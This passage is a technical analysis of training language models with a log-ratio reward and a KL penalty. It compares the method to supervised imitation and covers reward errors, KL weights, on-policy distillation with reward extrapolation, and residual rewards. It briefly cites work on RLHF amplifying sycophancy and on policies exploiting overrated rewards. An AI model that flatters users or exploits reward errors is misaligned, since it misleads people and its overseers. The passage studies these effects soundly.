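The KL penalty disappears if the reference is the current policy. The reward becomes log pD − log π, whose average under π is −KL(π‖pD). *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) derives this adversarial approach to imitation for language models. It requires retraining the classifier as the policy changes. A classifier trained once against the base model estimates log pD − log π0, and the KL penalty adds the remaining log π0 − log π.

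*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar but weaker result for robots and simulated bodies. With the log-ratio of expert to previously collected data as the reward, the policy's KL to the expert is at most the KL penalty minus the expected reward. The result is an inequality because the reward depends only on the states an agent visits, while the penalty also counts its actions. For text, the reward and the penalty both apply to whole responses, so the two sides are equal.

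### The conditions

The proofs make six assumptions:

1. The reward is the exact log-ratio, apart from a constant for each prompt.
2. The reward and the penalty have equal weight. Otherwise some power of π0 remains in the optimum.
3. The reward and the penalty use the same model. If they don't, the optimum is proportional to pD·πref/π0. Suppose a developer trains the reward against the base model's samples but penalizes distance from a fine-tuned model that already matches the demonstrator. In the toy case, the optimum is then about 0.03, 0.57 and 0.41, and A nearly vanishes.
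4. The base model gives positive probability to everything the demonstrator writes. If it could never write C, the best policy would be the demonstrator's distribution over A and B alone, 0.29 and 0.71. Its KL to pD would be log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36, and no further training would reduce it.
5. The policy class contains pD, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly.
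6. Training reaches the optimum.

For the last condition, the reverse-KL form measures how far an incomplete run leaves the policy from the demonstrator. If J falls short of its maximum by Δ, then KL(π‖pD) = Δ. A bound from Beltran-Velez and colleagues then implies that the frequency of any yes-or-no property, such as whether a response contains a refusal, differs between the policy and the demonstrator by at most √(Δ/2). A shortfall of 0.02 nats allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points.

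### What "reduces to imitation" means

SFT minimizes KL(pD‖π), and the log-ratio reward with its penalty minimizes KL(π‖pD). "Reduces to imitation" means only that the two methods have the same ideal target. They may still run different computations and produce different models when training stops early.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Log-ratio reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal target | pD | pD |
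| Divergence | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| Responses used to update the policy | Demonstrations | The policy's own samples |
| Feedback | A correct next token at every step | Usually one score per response |
| Quantity to estimate first | None | log pD − log π0 |

SFT and policy-gradient training take different paths, starting with the first step. Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit for each response in the toy case, and training starts at the base model. The average SFT gradient moves the logits of A, B and C in proportion to −0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which are the demonstrator's probabilities minus the model's. The average policy gradient moves them in proportion to −0.47, 0.30 and 0.17. It raises C's logit less because each response's gradient is multiplied by the policy's probability of writing that response, and the policy rarely writes C.

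For a very rare response, the difference is much larger. Suppose the demonstrator gives a response 10% of the time and the policy gives it once in a million. The SFT gradient for its logit is 0.1. The average policy gradient is roughly 0.00001, and all of it comes from the one sample in a million that contains the response. A realistic run would never draw that sample. SFT can teach such a response directly, whereas reinforcement learning has to make it more likely through similar responses that the policy does sample.

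### When the policy cannot match the demonstrator

If no policy in the class equals pD, the two methods usually have different optima.

Suppose 49% of a demonstrator's letters are formal throughout, 49% are casual throughout, 1% start formal and end casual, and 1% start casual and end formal. The policy is too simple to let the ending depend on the opening, so it can only set how often each is formal.

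| Training objective | Both formal | Both casual | Mixed | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (SFT) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Reverse KL (log-ratio reward) | 0.95 | 0.0006 | 0.05 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

SFT reproduces the overall frequency of formal openings and formal endings, but half of its letters change tone in the middle. The policy trained on the reward writes consistent letters, but almost none are casual. A policy that writes consistent letters but almost no formal ones scores equally well, so which policy training finds depends on the starting point. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the same pattern when fitting one normal distribution to a target with two peaks. Forward KL has a single solution that spans both peaks, while reverse KL has a separate solution at each peak.

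The better method depends on the use. A person who wants one good letter would choose the reward-trained policy, while a researcher simulating a population of letter writers would choose SFT.

It also depends on the policy class. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) models a target with one peak for old knowledge and one for a new task, and trains a policy that can have only one peak. When the new-task score has risen by 0.9, the old-task score has fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. If the policy has a peak for each, the old-task score falls less under reverse KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that reverse KL can then move the new peak into place without disturbing the old one.

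The letter example exaggerates, because real language models do let the ending depend on the opening, but they still can't represent every distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites constructions in which filtering an ordinary language model's responses with a simple yes-or-no check produces a distribution that no model of the same kind can match. It warns that the best reachable policy may then look little like the target. Nobody knows how often this happens with a human demonstrator, because nobody can write down pD and check.

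### Errors in the reward

A trained classifier never gives the exact log-ratio. Let its score be r(x,y) + ε(x,y), where ε is the error. Substituting this into the closed form gives

π̂(y|x) = pD(y|x) · exp( ε(x,y) ) / E_pD[ exp(ε) ]

If the reward model overrates one response by ε relative to another, the optimal policy π̂ gives the overrated response odds against the other that are too high by a factor of exp(ε). Better policy optimization doesn't correct this error, because it only brings the policy closer to π̂.

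Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly and is off by 1 on C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best policy if C is overrated by 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Best policy if C is underrated by 1 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Overrating C adds 24 percentage points to its probability, and underrating it removes 16. The asymmetry is much greater for rare responses. If the demonstrator gives a response once in 10,000 times and the reward model overrates it by 10, that response makes up 69% of the best policy's responses. Underrating it by 10 only lowers its probability from 0.01% to almost zero.

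Overrating also makes training look better than it is. With C overrated by 1, the measured objective can reach 0.42, but the policy that reaches it has a true J of −0.12, and no policy's true J exceeds zero.

Reward errors can distort the policy even when they average to zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a KL-penalized reward makes a trait more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the base policy's responses with the trait than among those without it. Because π̂ is pD reweighted by exp(ε), the same theorem applies with the demonstrator in place of the base policy and ε in place of r/β. Suppose half of the demonstrator's responses are long, and ε is 0 for every short response and +2 or −2, equally often, for long ones. The average error is zero in both groups, but the average of exp(ε) is 1 for short responses and 3.76 for long ones, so π̂ produces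 long responses 79% of the time.

A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so moving 30% of the probability to a bad response takes it away from the demonstrations and raises the SFT loss by about 0.36. A reward model's scores have no such constraint. If neither the demonstrator nor the base model produced a response during data collection, overrating it doesn't raise the classifier's loss, and the error only matters once the policy begins to write that response. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) addresses this problem for preference data by training a reward model to give cautious scores. Policies trained on the cautious reward did better without a KL penalty, while those trained on an ordinary reward did much better with one. A log-ratio reward, however, needs the penalty even when every score is exact, to keep the policy's distribution from collapsing.

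Some errors come from differences that the reward model can't detect. If it can tell A from the others but can't tell B from C, the most accurate score it can give both is log(0.8/0.3). The best policy then writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.20, 0.53 and 0.27. It matches the demonstrator on how often to write A, and keeps the base model's two-to-one preference for B over C. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that, in general, a reward that depends only on certain features leads to the smallest change from the base model, measured by KL, that gives those features the demonstrator's distribution.

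Sun and van der Schaar also worry that a classifier trained on demonstrations and base-model samples may reward the demonstrator's verb choices or formatting instead of quality. This can happen even without estimation error. If the demonstrator uses certain verbs more often than the base model does, the exact log-ratio rewards them, and a perfect imitator would use them too. In that case the objection is to the target, because a developer who wants the expert's judgment without the expert's mannerisms doesn't want pD. SFT has the same drawback.

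### The demonstrator's distribution and the finite dataset

Developers have only a finite sample from pD, often a single response per prompt. We write p̂D for the empirical distribution of that sample. If the only demonstration for a prompt is B, then p̂D gives B probability 1, even though the expert would have written something else half the time.

Both proofs also hold with p̂D in place of pD. The exact log-ratio becomes log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 for B and minus infinity for A and C, so the best policy always writes B. Perfectly minimizing the SFT loss on the same dataset gives the same policy. The two methods therefore share an ideal target both with unlimited data, where the target is the demonstrator, and with the actual dataset, where it is a copy of the dataset.

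A perfect classifier on a finite dataset makes a bad reward because it gives high scores to the exact texts in the dataset and low scores to everything else, including new responses the expert could easily have written. Its training loss is as low as possible, but a policy that maximizes the resulting reward recites the dataset. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) identifies a related failure in flexible ratio estimators and calls it train-loss hacking. With some losses, a neural network can keep reducing the loss by raising the estimated ratio at the training points without limit.

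Research on other generative models suggests that they eventually memorize their training data if trained too well, and that stopping early can avoid this. *Generalization and Memorization* (2020) defines memorization as convergence to the sample's distribution instead of the one behind it. *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (2021) analyzes a model trained with the help of a classifier, and proves that it approximates the true distribution well if training stops at the right time but converges to the training samples if training continues. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on 6,000 images produced nearly pixel-perfect copies of them. In its tests with a fixed model size, models memorized sets of 1,000 to 5,000 images after enough training, but did not memorize sets of 10,000 to 50,000.

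These results are about images and abstract densities, but the same reasoning applies to text. Good imitation depends on stopping short of the exact optimum on the dataset and on sharing parameters across prompts, so that what a model learns from one demonstration affects its responses to other prompts. The proofs do not cover how well either method generalizes in this sense.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures how concentrated a model is by the chance that two of its responses are identical, and splits the gap between a trained policy and human responses into two parts. One part comes from limited data, limited model capacity and incomplete optimization. The other comes from the objective, and remains even with unlimited data if the best policy differs from the human distribution. The second part is zero for an exact log-ratio reward at equal weight,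 so if a policy trained with that reward is less varied than the demonstrator, the cause is estimation or training.

### Whether the reward adds information

The reward model might seem to contribute something new, because it trains on the base model's samples as well as the demonstrations and then scores thousands of responses that no expert wrote.

The data-processing inequality implies that anything computed from a dataset, with or without random numbers, carries at most as much information about the demonstrator as the dataset does. Swamy and colleagues base their argument about information loss on this inequality.

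For example, suppose the demonstrator is one of two experts. The first writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Ten demonstrations contain two A's, five B's and three C's, which favors the first expert by (0.5/0.3)⁵ · (0.3/0.5)³ ≈ 2.8 to 1. The developer then draws a million base-model samples, trains a classifier on them and the ten demonstrations, and scores a million responses from the policy. Given the ten demonstrations, the outcomes of these steps have the same probabilities whichever expert wrote them, so the ratio stays at 2.8 to 1.

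The base model's samples do contain information, but it is information about π0. The developer already has π0, and it cancels from the optimum.

Swamy and colleagues add that sampling from the policy is unnecessary in principle, because the reward and the reference model already determine the best policy. In the toy case, three multiplications were enough to compute it. They also prove a counterpart of the reduction for preference data, which holds for finite datasets too. If the reward models and policies can express the same set of functions, and optimization is exact, then learning a reward and optimizing it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the data directly.

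The argument covers only the information in the demonstrations. A reward model built from a larger pretrained model, or one that uses hand-picked features, adds outside knowledge. That knowledge could improve the policy, but the improvement would come from the extra input, not from the log-ratio.

A more serious limitation is that the data-processing inequality ignores how much computation a learner needs. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules of a game and matches against itself. By the standard measures of information it learned almost nothing, since the rules already determine the best moves. They propose measuring how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and show that computation can increase this amount. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026)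 draws a similar distinction for reinforcement learning with random rewards. It proves that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the model making better use of information already in its inputs.

A learned reward could help in the same way. SFT may not extract all the information in the ten demonstrations, and training through a reward may extract more. But neither method can identify the expert at better than 2.8 to 1 odds without another demonstration or other outside evidence.

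## What happens when the reward and the penalty have different weights

The best policy under the log-ratio reward matches the demonstrator only when the reward and the KL penalty have equal weight. If β is above 1, the best policy is a compromise between the demonstrator and the base model. If β is below 1, it differs from the base model in the same direction as the demonstrator, but by more.

### The best policy at any KL weight

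The best policy is the base model reweighted by exp(r/β). Since r is a log-ratio, dividing it by β raises the ratio to the power 1/β:

π∗(y|x) = π0(y|x) · ( pD(y|x)/π0(y|x) )^(1/β) / Z(x) = π0(y|x)^(1−1/β) · pD(y|x)^(1/β) / Z(x)

At β = 1 the exponents are 0 and 1, so the base model drops out. Other weights give these policies in the toy case:

| KL weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
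| β = 1 (the demonstrator) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

When β is above 1, both exponents are positive and sum to one, so π∗ is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. It minimizes a weighted sum of two reverse KLs, (1/β)·KL(π‖pD) + (1 − 1/β)·KL(π‖π0). At β = 2 the weights are equal, and A is still the policy's most likely output, as it is for the base model.

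When β is below 1, the exponent on π0 is negative, so a response loses probability for being common under the base model. Yang and colleagues rewrite the objective in a way that separates this effect from imitation. In the notation used here,

J(π)/β = (1/β − 1) · E_π[ log( pD(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) ] − KL(π‖pD)

The KL term pulls the policy toward the demonstrator. The other term rewards responses that are likelier under the demonstrator than under the base model, and it grows as β shrinks. C is 3 times as likely under the demonstrator as under the base model, while B is 2.5 times as likely. The demonstrator writes B more often than C, but because C has the higher ratio, the policy writes C more often than B once β falls below about 0.26. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1.

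In the earlier continuous example, with demonstrations around 10 and base samples around 0, the best policy is a normal distribution around 10/β. At β = 0.5 its mean is 20, a value the demonstrator almost never produces. Z is always finite when β is 1 or above, but at smaller β it can be infinite, and then no best policy exists. In this example, that would happen at any β of 0.5 or less if the demonstrator's variance were 2 instead of 1.

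### What a small KL weight rewards

Below β = 1, the policy exaggerates whatever distinguishes demonstrations from base-model text, even if it doesn't make responses better. Suppose an expert ends 5% of responses with a proverb, the base model does so 0.01% of the time, and their responses are otherwise alike. The optimal policy ends 20% of its responses with a proverb at β = 0.8, and 97% at β = 0.5. If the expert and the base model get their arithmetic right equally often, correct arithmetic earns no bonus at any β.

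With an ordinary reward model, β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The log-ratio has a natural scale, so its β can be compared across methods. The clearest published values come from papers on on-policy distillation, where a teacher model takes the demonstrator's place. They multiply the reward by λ = 1/β and usually set λ = 1.25, which is β = 0.8. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), for example, uses this value in every configuration of its baseline with the scaled reward.

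Other methods use much lower KL weights. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) tested a related method, Direct-OPD, which rewards the student with the log-ratio between a teacher and the checkpoint that the teacher was trained from. With its default KL weight, which starts at 1 and adapts during training, Direct-OPD averaged 34.1 on three mathematics contests, against 31.1 with a fixed weight of 0.1 and 32.2 with 0.01. A weight of 0.01 multiplies the log-ratio by 100, which would be disastrous at the exact optimum. The modest difference in scores suggests that training stopped long before reaching that optimum. Direct preference training also typically uses a small β.

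### Other ways of changing the target

Developers often change the reward itself, and this moves the optimum even when β = 1. The most common change is to use some function of the classifier's probability D instead of its logit. Substituting each reward into the closed form gives:

| Reward at β = 1 | Best policy is proportional to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, log(D/(1−D)) | pD | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
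| log D | pD·π0/(pD + π0) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| −log(1−D) | pD + π0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| D | π0·exp(D) | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

If the reward is −log(1−D), the best policy is an even mixture of the demonstrator and the base model. If the reward is log D, which Wiliński and colleagues used, the best policy is the normalized harmonic mean of the two, so it gives low probability to any output that either of them rarely produces. Both rewards move the policy only part of the way from the base model to the demonstrator, even when the classifier is perfect.

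D itself lies between 0 and 1, so at β = 1 it can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of e ≈ 2.7. Lowering β to 0.23 nearly fixes the toy case, giving 0.21, 0.50 and 0.29, because the log-ratios there are small, but it doesn't fix cases with large log-ratios. If one response is 10 times as likely under the demonstrator as under the base model and another is 1,000 times as likely, their values of D are 0.909 and 0.999. At β = 0.23, the odds shift toward the second response by a factor of about 1.5, instead of the 100 needed to match the demonstrator.

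Clipping the logit has a similar effect at the extremes. The demonstrator gives the earlier response with a log-ratio of 11.5 10% of the time, and the base model gives it once in a million. If the developer caps rewards at 5, the best policy gives it about once in 6,000 times. The cap makes such responses too rare, but it also limits the damage when the reward model badly overrates a rare response. It is a problem for long responses, whose log-ratios can easily exceed the cap. All responses above the cap earn the same reward, so the policy keeps the base model's relative probabilities among them.

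Per-prompt normalization also changes the relative weights, but is harder to notice. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, s. Subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing the reward and not the penalty by s has the same effect as setting β = s for that prompt. In the toy case, s is 1.02 over the base model's samples, so almost nothing changes.

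Suppose the base model already nearly matches the demonstrator on another prompt, giving the three responses probabilities of 0.22, 0.49 and 0.29 where the demonstrator gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Here s is 0.05, and the best policy becomes 0.02, 0.55 and 0.43. Normalization has nearly eliminated the first response, which the demonstrator gives a fifth of the time. The distortion is worst on prompts where the base model is already closest to the demonstrator. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing avoids the problem, because the division then scales both terms equally and changes only the size of the training steps.

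Setting β = 0 removes the penalty. The policy then always produces the response with the highest log-ratio, which may be rare under both the demonstrator and the base model. Only the adversarial approach needs no separate penalty, because it keeps retraining the classifier against the current policy.

### Scaling the reward in on-policy distillation

With human demonstrations, it is hard to tell the effect of β from the effect of errors in the estimated ratio. On-policy distillation avoids this difficulty, because developers can compute the ratio exactly. Its usual objective, the reverse KL to a teacher πT, is the equal-weight case, and Yang and colleagues generalize it by multiplying the log-ratio reward by λ:

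E_π[ λ·log( πT(y|x)/πref(y|x) ) ] − KL(π‖πref)

The optimum is the formula above with the teacher in place of the demonstrator:

log π∗ = log πT + (λ − 1)·(log πT − log πref) + constant

They call λ < 1 reward interpolation and λ > 1 reward extrapolation, and they refer to distillation with λ > 1 as ExOPD.

Their main experiment starts with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, in its non-thinking mode. To make the teachers, they trained one copy with GRPO on 57,000 hard mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and another on programming problems. The original model was both the student and the reference. They tried λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, training for 50 steps, and measured accuracy on four sets of competition problems with 32 attempts per problem.

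| Model | Mathematics average | Programming average |
|---|---|---|
| Original student (λ = 0) | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

At λ = 1, the student roughly reproduced the teacher, as the theory predicts. Accuracy and response length rose steadily as λ increased from 0 to 1. At λ = 1.25, the student outscored its teacher by 2 points in mathematics and 0.9 in programming, but at λ = 1.5 accuracy fell and training could become unstable. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the student favoring tokens whose log-ratios are very large because of some bias.

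They also considered whether the student outscored the teacher only because the teacher's training had stopped early. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher to 46.9, short of the student's 48.0. But when they trained the mathematics teacher for 1,200 steps instead of 500, it reached 51.9, and the student at λ = 1.25 reached 52.2. The margin shrank from 2 points to 0.3, so part of the original gain probably came from continuing an improvement that reinforcement learning had not finished.

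At λ = 1 the reference cancels, but at any other value it determines the direction of extrapolation. This matters most when the teacher is larger than the student. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and the student's own starting point as the reference, λ = 1.25 raised the mathematics score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1 to 25.4 and that of a 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 45.3. That log-ratio mixes what the teacher learned in post-training with every other difference between a large model and a small one. Using the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the reference isolates what reinforcement learning changed. Yang and colleagues tested this reference with their 4-billion-parameter teachers and the 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the results improved on ordinary ExOPD in mathematics and programming. Using this reference requires access to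 the earlier checkpoint and more computation.

Working on image generation, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) go further in *DreOPD* and deliberately worsen the reference by adding noise or storing its weights less precisely. In their idealized model, a worse reference lies farther back along the same line, so using one has the same effect as increasing λ.

The training gradient in these language experiments is an approximation. The exact gradient credits each token with its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, since an early choice affects what follows. Yang and colleagues keep only the token's own term:

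A_t = λ·log( πT(y_t)/πref(y_t) ) − log( π(y_t)/πref(y_t) )

Each probability here is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Their paper prints the expression with the opposite sign, as a cost. At λ = 1 the approximation leaves the optimum unchanged, because a student that matches the teacher at every token also matches it on whole responses. At other values the approximation changes the optimum. For example, suppose the teacher and the reference each choose between two openings with equal probability. After the first opening, they assign the same probabilities to the next token. After the second, the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. At λ = 2, the best policy over whole responses chooses the second opening 62% of the time, because it leads to a larger reward, whereas token-by-token training leaves it at 50%.

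### Problems with uniform extrapolation

Later experiments in 2026 gave mixed results on whether λ = 1.25 helps. Sun, Ma and colleagues (*REOPD*, 2026) ran nearly the same mathematics experiment as Yang and colleagues and got a similar gain. Li, Chen and colleagues (*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, 2026) tried four other pairs of models, and the student fell short of its teacher every time. The table gives average mathematics scores. The contests differ between papers, so scores are comparable only within a row.

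| Source | Teacher → student | Teacher | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B after RL → Qwen3-4B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B after RL → Qwen3-4B | 46.0 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-4B-Base | 77.8 | 27.6 | 32.1 |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B → Qwen3-8B-Base | 78.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B after RL → R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
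| Li, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B after RL → Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B after RL → Llama-3.2-3B | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Phi-4-mini after RL → Phi-4-mini | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

One reason for the failures is noise. At each position, the student samples a single token and uses its log-ratio as the training signal. Li, Chen and colleagues show that the extrapolated part of this signal adds variance proportional to (λ − 1)², which remains even when the student matches the teacher. On the R1-Distill pair, the total variance was 12.6 times as high at λ = 2 as at λ = 1. On three of the four pairs, reinforcement learning had improved the teacher by only 2.8 to 6 points, so the signal was small relative to the noise, and the extrapolated student was worse than before any distillation. The noise comes from the training process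 rather than the target, and more samples would reduce it.

Their remedy is to extrapolate the network's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. They push the student's activations beyond the teacher's, in the direction that reinforcement learning moved them. Once the response is fixed, this involves no sampling noise. At λ = 1.25, the method beat the teacher's average on all four pairs, although three of the margins were within one standard deviation across training runs.

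A second problem is that log-ratio errors that are small on average can have large effects on rare tokens. Suppose the teacher gives a group of tokens a total probability of 1 in 10,000, and the log-ratio overrates them by 9.2. The root-mean-square error over the teacher's own tokens is only 0.09, yet at λ = 2 the target gives this group half the probability. Fang and colleagues prove that this can happen at a fixed λ however accurate the log-ratio is on average. They therefore limit the KL between the target and the teacher at each position. With their usual limit of 1 nat, this group could get at most 18% of the probability.

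In the 8B-to-4B setting, the full method scored 47.2. Removing the limit lowered the score to 43.3, and removing extrapolation lowered it to 34.2, so extrapolation contributed far more than the limit. It is unclear how tight the limit should be. In the 30B-to-8B setting, loosening it from 1 to 16 nats raised the score from 43.2 to 48.5.

Sun and colleagues instead vary λ from token to token. They extrapolate strongly where the student and teacher assign the sampled token similar probabilities, and hardly at all where the probabilities differ. Every token keeps the ordinary pull toward the teacher, and λ never exceeds 2. This method scored 47.7 in mathematics, and removing the token weights cut the score to 43.4. The average λ rose to about 1.85 late in training, well above 1.25, the best uniform value for mathematics. This suggests that a minority of tokens causes the damage, rather than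 strong extrapolation itself. The method also removes the need to tune λ for each domain. With a uniform value, programming did best at λ = 1.5, and 1.25 was worse than no extrapolation. However, the adaptive method never beat the best uniform λ in each setting by more than 0.42 points.

Extrapolation can also work exactly as the formula says and still make the student worse, because the teacher's mistakes are part of what distinguishes it from the reference. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early about a fifth of the time, then distilled students from them. In a student that already made this mistake 1.3% of the time, the error rate rose by 19.8 percentage points at λ = 1, to about the teacher's rate, and by 48.1 points at λ = 1.4, to more than twice the teacher's rate. Applying the general formula to this one decision predicts a rate of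 about 43% at λ = 1.4, close to the observed 49%. Students that almost never made the mistake generally didn't pick it up within the 42 training steps at either value of λ. Li, Jiang and colleagues trace this to the reverse-KL update, which changes a token's score in proportion to the probability the student already gives that token. Computing the update over the whole vocabulary, instead of from one sampled token, made almost no difference.

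Response length is a milder case of the same thing. Yang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer as λ grew. When Li, Jiang and colleagues repeated a version of the mathematics experiment, larger values of λ reduced accuracy with a 16,000-token limit on responses and increased it with a 32,000-token limit. Yang and colleagues used the shorter limit, so truncated answers may account for some of the decline they saw at λ = 1.5.

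### Whether human demonstrations would give the same gains

All of these experiments use a model as the teacher, and the successes depend on how that teacher differs from the reference. Lin and colleagues prove that raising λ never lowers the expected reward if the teacher is the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty to the reference. In that case, the log-ratio equals the reward up to a scale factor and a constant. Yang and colleagues' mathematics teacher roughly fits this description because it began as the reference model and changed only through training on correct answers, although that training used no KL penalty and stopped after a fixed number of steps.

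Although a human expert did not begin as the base model, pD can still be written as π0 reweighted by the exponential of some reward. That reward is just the log-ratio, so the theorem shows only that lowering β raises the average log-ratio. A developer can't infer anything about quality from that increase.

A more useful condition applies to any measure of quality q(x,y). Differentiating the best policy's average quality with respect to 1/β gives

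d E_π∗[q] / d(1/β) = Cov_π∗( q, log pD − log π0 )

At β = 1 the best policy is the demonstrator, so the covariance is over the demonstrator's responses. Going slightly past the demonstrator therefore improves quality exactly when the demonstrator's better responses tend to be least like the base model's. A developer could check this before training by having people grade a sample of demonstrations and comparing the grades with the reward model's scores.

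For a teacher trained on correct answers, a positive relationship is likely. For human experts, it could be positive or negative, because experts differ from a base model in their insight and specialist knowledge, but also in their typing errors, abrupt endings and personal habits.

A positive relationship at β = 1 doesn't justify a very small β. Suppose that in the toy case A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0.5. The demonstrator's average is 0.65. The best policy averages 0.77 at β = 0.5, but only 0.62 at β = 0.1, where it mostly writes C.

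With human demonstrations, a trained classifier also has to estimate the ratio, and the best policy divides that estimate, including its errors, by β. If the classifier overrates C by 1, the best policy's probability of writing C rises from 41% to 84% at β = 0.5, but only from 20% to 29% at β = 2. With a poor classifier, a β somewhat above 1 can therefore bring the policy closer to the demonstrator than β = 1 would.

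The improvement from a better reference is also harder to reproduce when the expert is a person. For a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, the checkpoint from before that training shares nearly everything with the teacher except what the training changed. A person has no such checkpoint. The nearest substitute is a model already fine-tuned on the expert's demonstrations. That model has picked up much of the expert's format and phrasing, so less of the remaining difference is a matter of style.

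## Residual rewards from a fine-tuned model's samples

Developers usually start by fine-tuning a base model on demonstrations. If they then want to learn a reward from the same demonstrations, either the base model or the fine-tuned model can generate the negatives, and either can serve as the reference for the KL penalty. Sampling the negatives from the fine-tuned model gives a residual reward, ideally log pD(y|x) − log πSFT(y|x). It is positive for responses that the fine-tuned model still produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. Whether optimizing this reward helps depends on the penalty, because using the base model as the reference can undo much of the fine-tuning.

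### What fine-tuning leaves over

As noted earlier, the log-ratio reward is the sum of the residual reward and log πSFT − log π0, the part that fine-tuning has already dealt with. Suppose fine-tuning in the toy case stopped partway:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (π0) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned model (πSFT) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Demonstrator (pD) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
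| Residual reward | −0.56 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| log πSFT − log π0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Log-ratio reward | −1.25 | 0.92 | 1.10 |

C has the highest log-ratio reward, but B has the highest residual reward, because fine-tuning has already brought C closer to its proper frequency than B is to its own.

A classifier can learn only the differences between the demonstrations and the fine-tuned model's samples on its training prompts. If the fine-tuned model has memorized the demonstrations, its samples on those prompts are near copies of them, and the estimated residual is close to zero even though the model may still be far from the expert on new prompts. Setting aside some demonstrations for the reward model avoids this but leaves fewer for fine-tuning.

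### Matching the reference to the negatives

At β = 1, the best policy is the reference model multiplied by exp(r) and normalized. With the residual reward and the fine-tuned model as the reference, πSFT cancels and the best policy is pD. With the base model as the reference, nothing cancels:

π∗(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · pD(y|x) / πSFT(y|x)

In the toy case, this gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16. That policy's reverse KL to the demonstrator is 0.25, compared with 0.06 for the fine-tuned model. Starting from the fine-tuned model and optimizing perfectly would therefore make the reverse KL about four times as large.

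Better fine-tuning makes the mismatch worse. If πSFT equaled pD, the residual reward would be zero for every response. Only the penalty would remain, so the best policy would be the penalty's reference model. Using the fine-tuned model as the reference would correctly leave the policy unchanged, but using the base model would undo the fine-tuning.

Changing β doesn't repair this in general. With the base model as the reference, β = 0.36 gives 0.22, 0.54 and 0.24, which is fairly close to the demonstrator, but no value gets all three probabilities right. The exact repair is to add log πSFT − log π0 to the residual reward, which needs no further training. This works because, for any policy,

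KL(π‖πSFT) = KL(π‖π0) − E_π[ log πSFT(y|x) − log π0(y|x) ]

Switching the reference from the base model to the fine-tuned model is therefore the same as adding that term to the reward.

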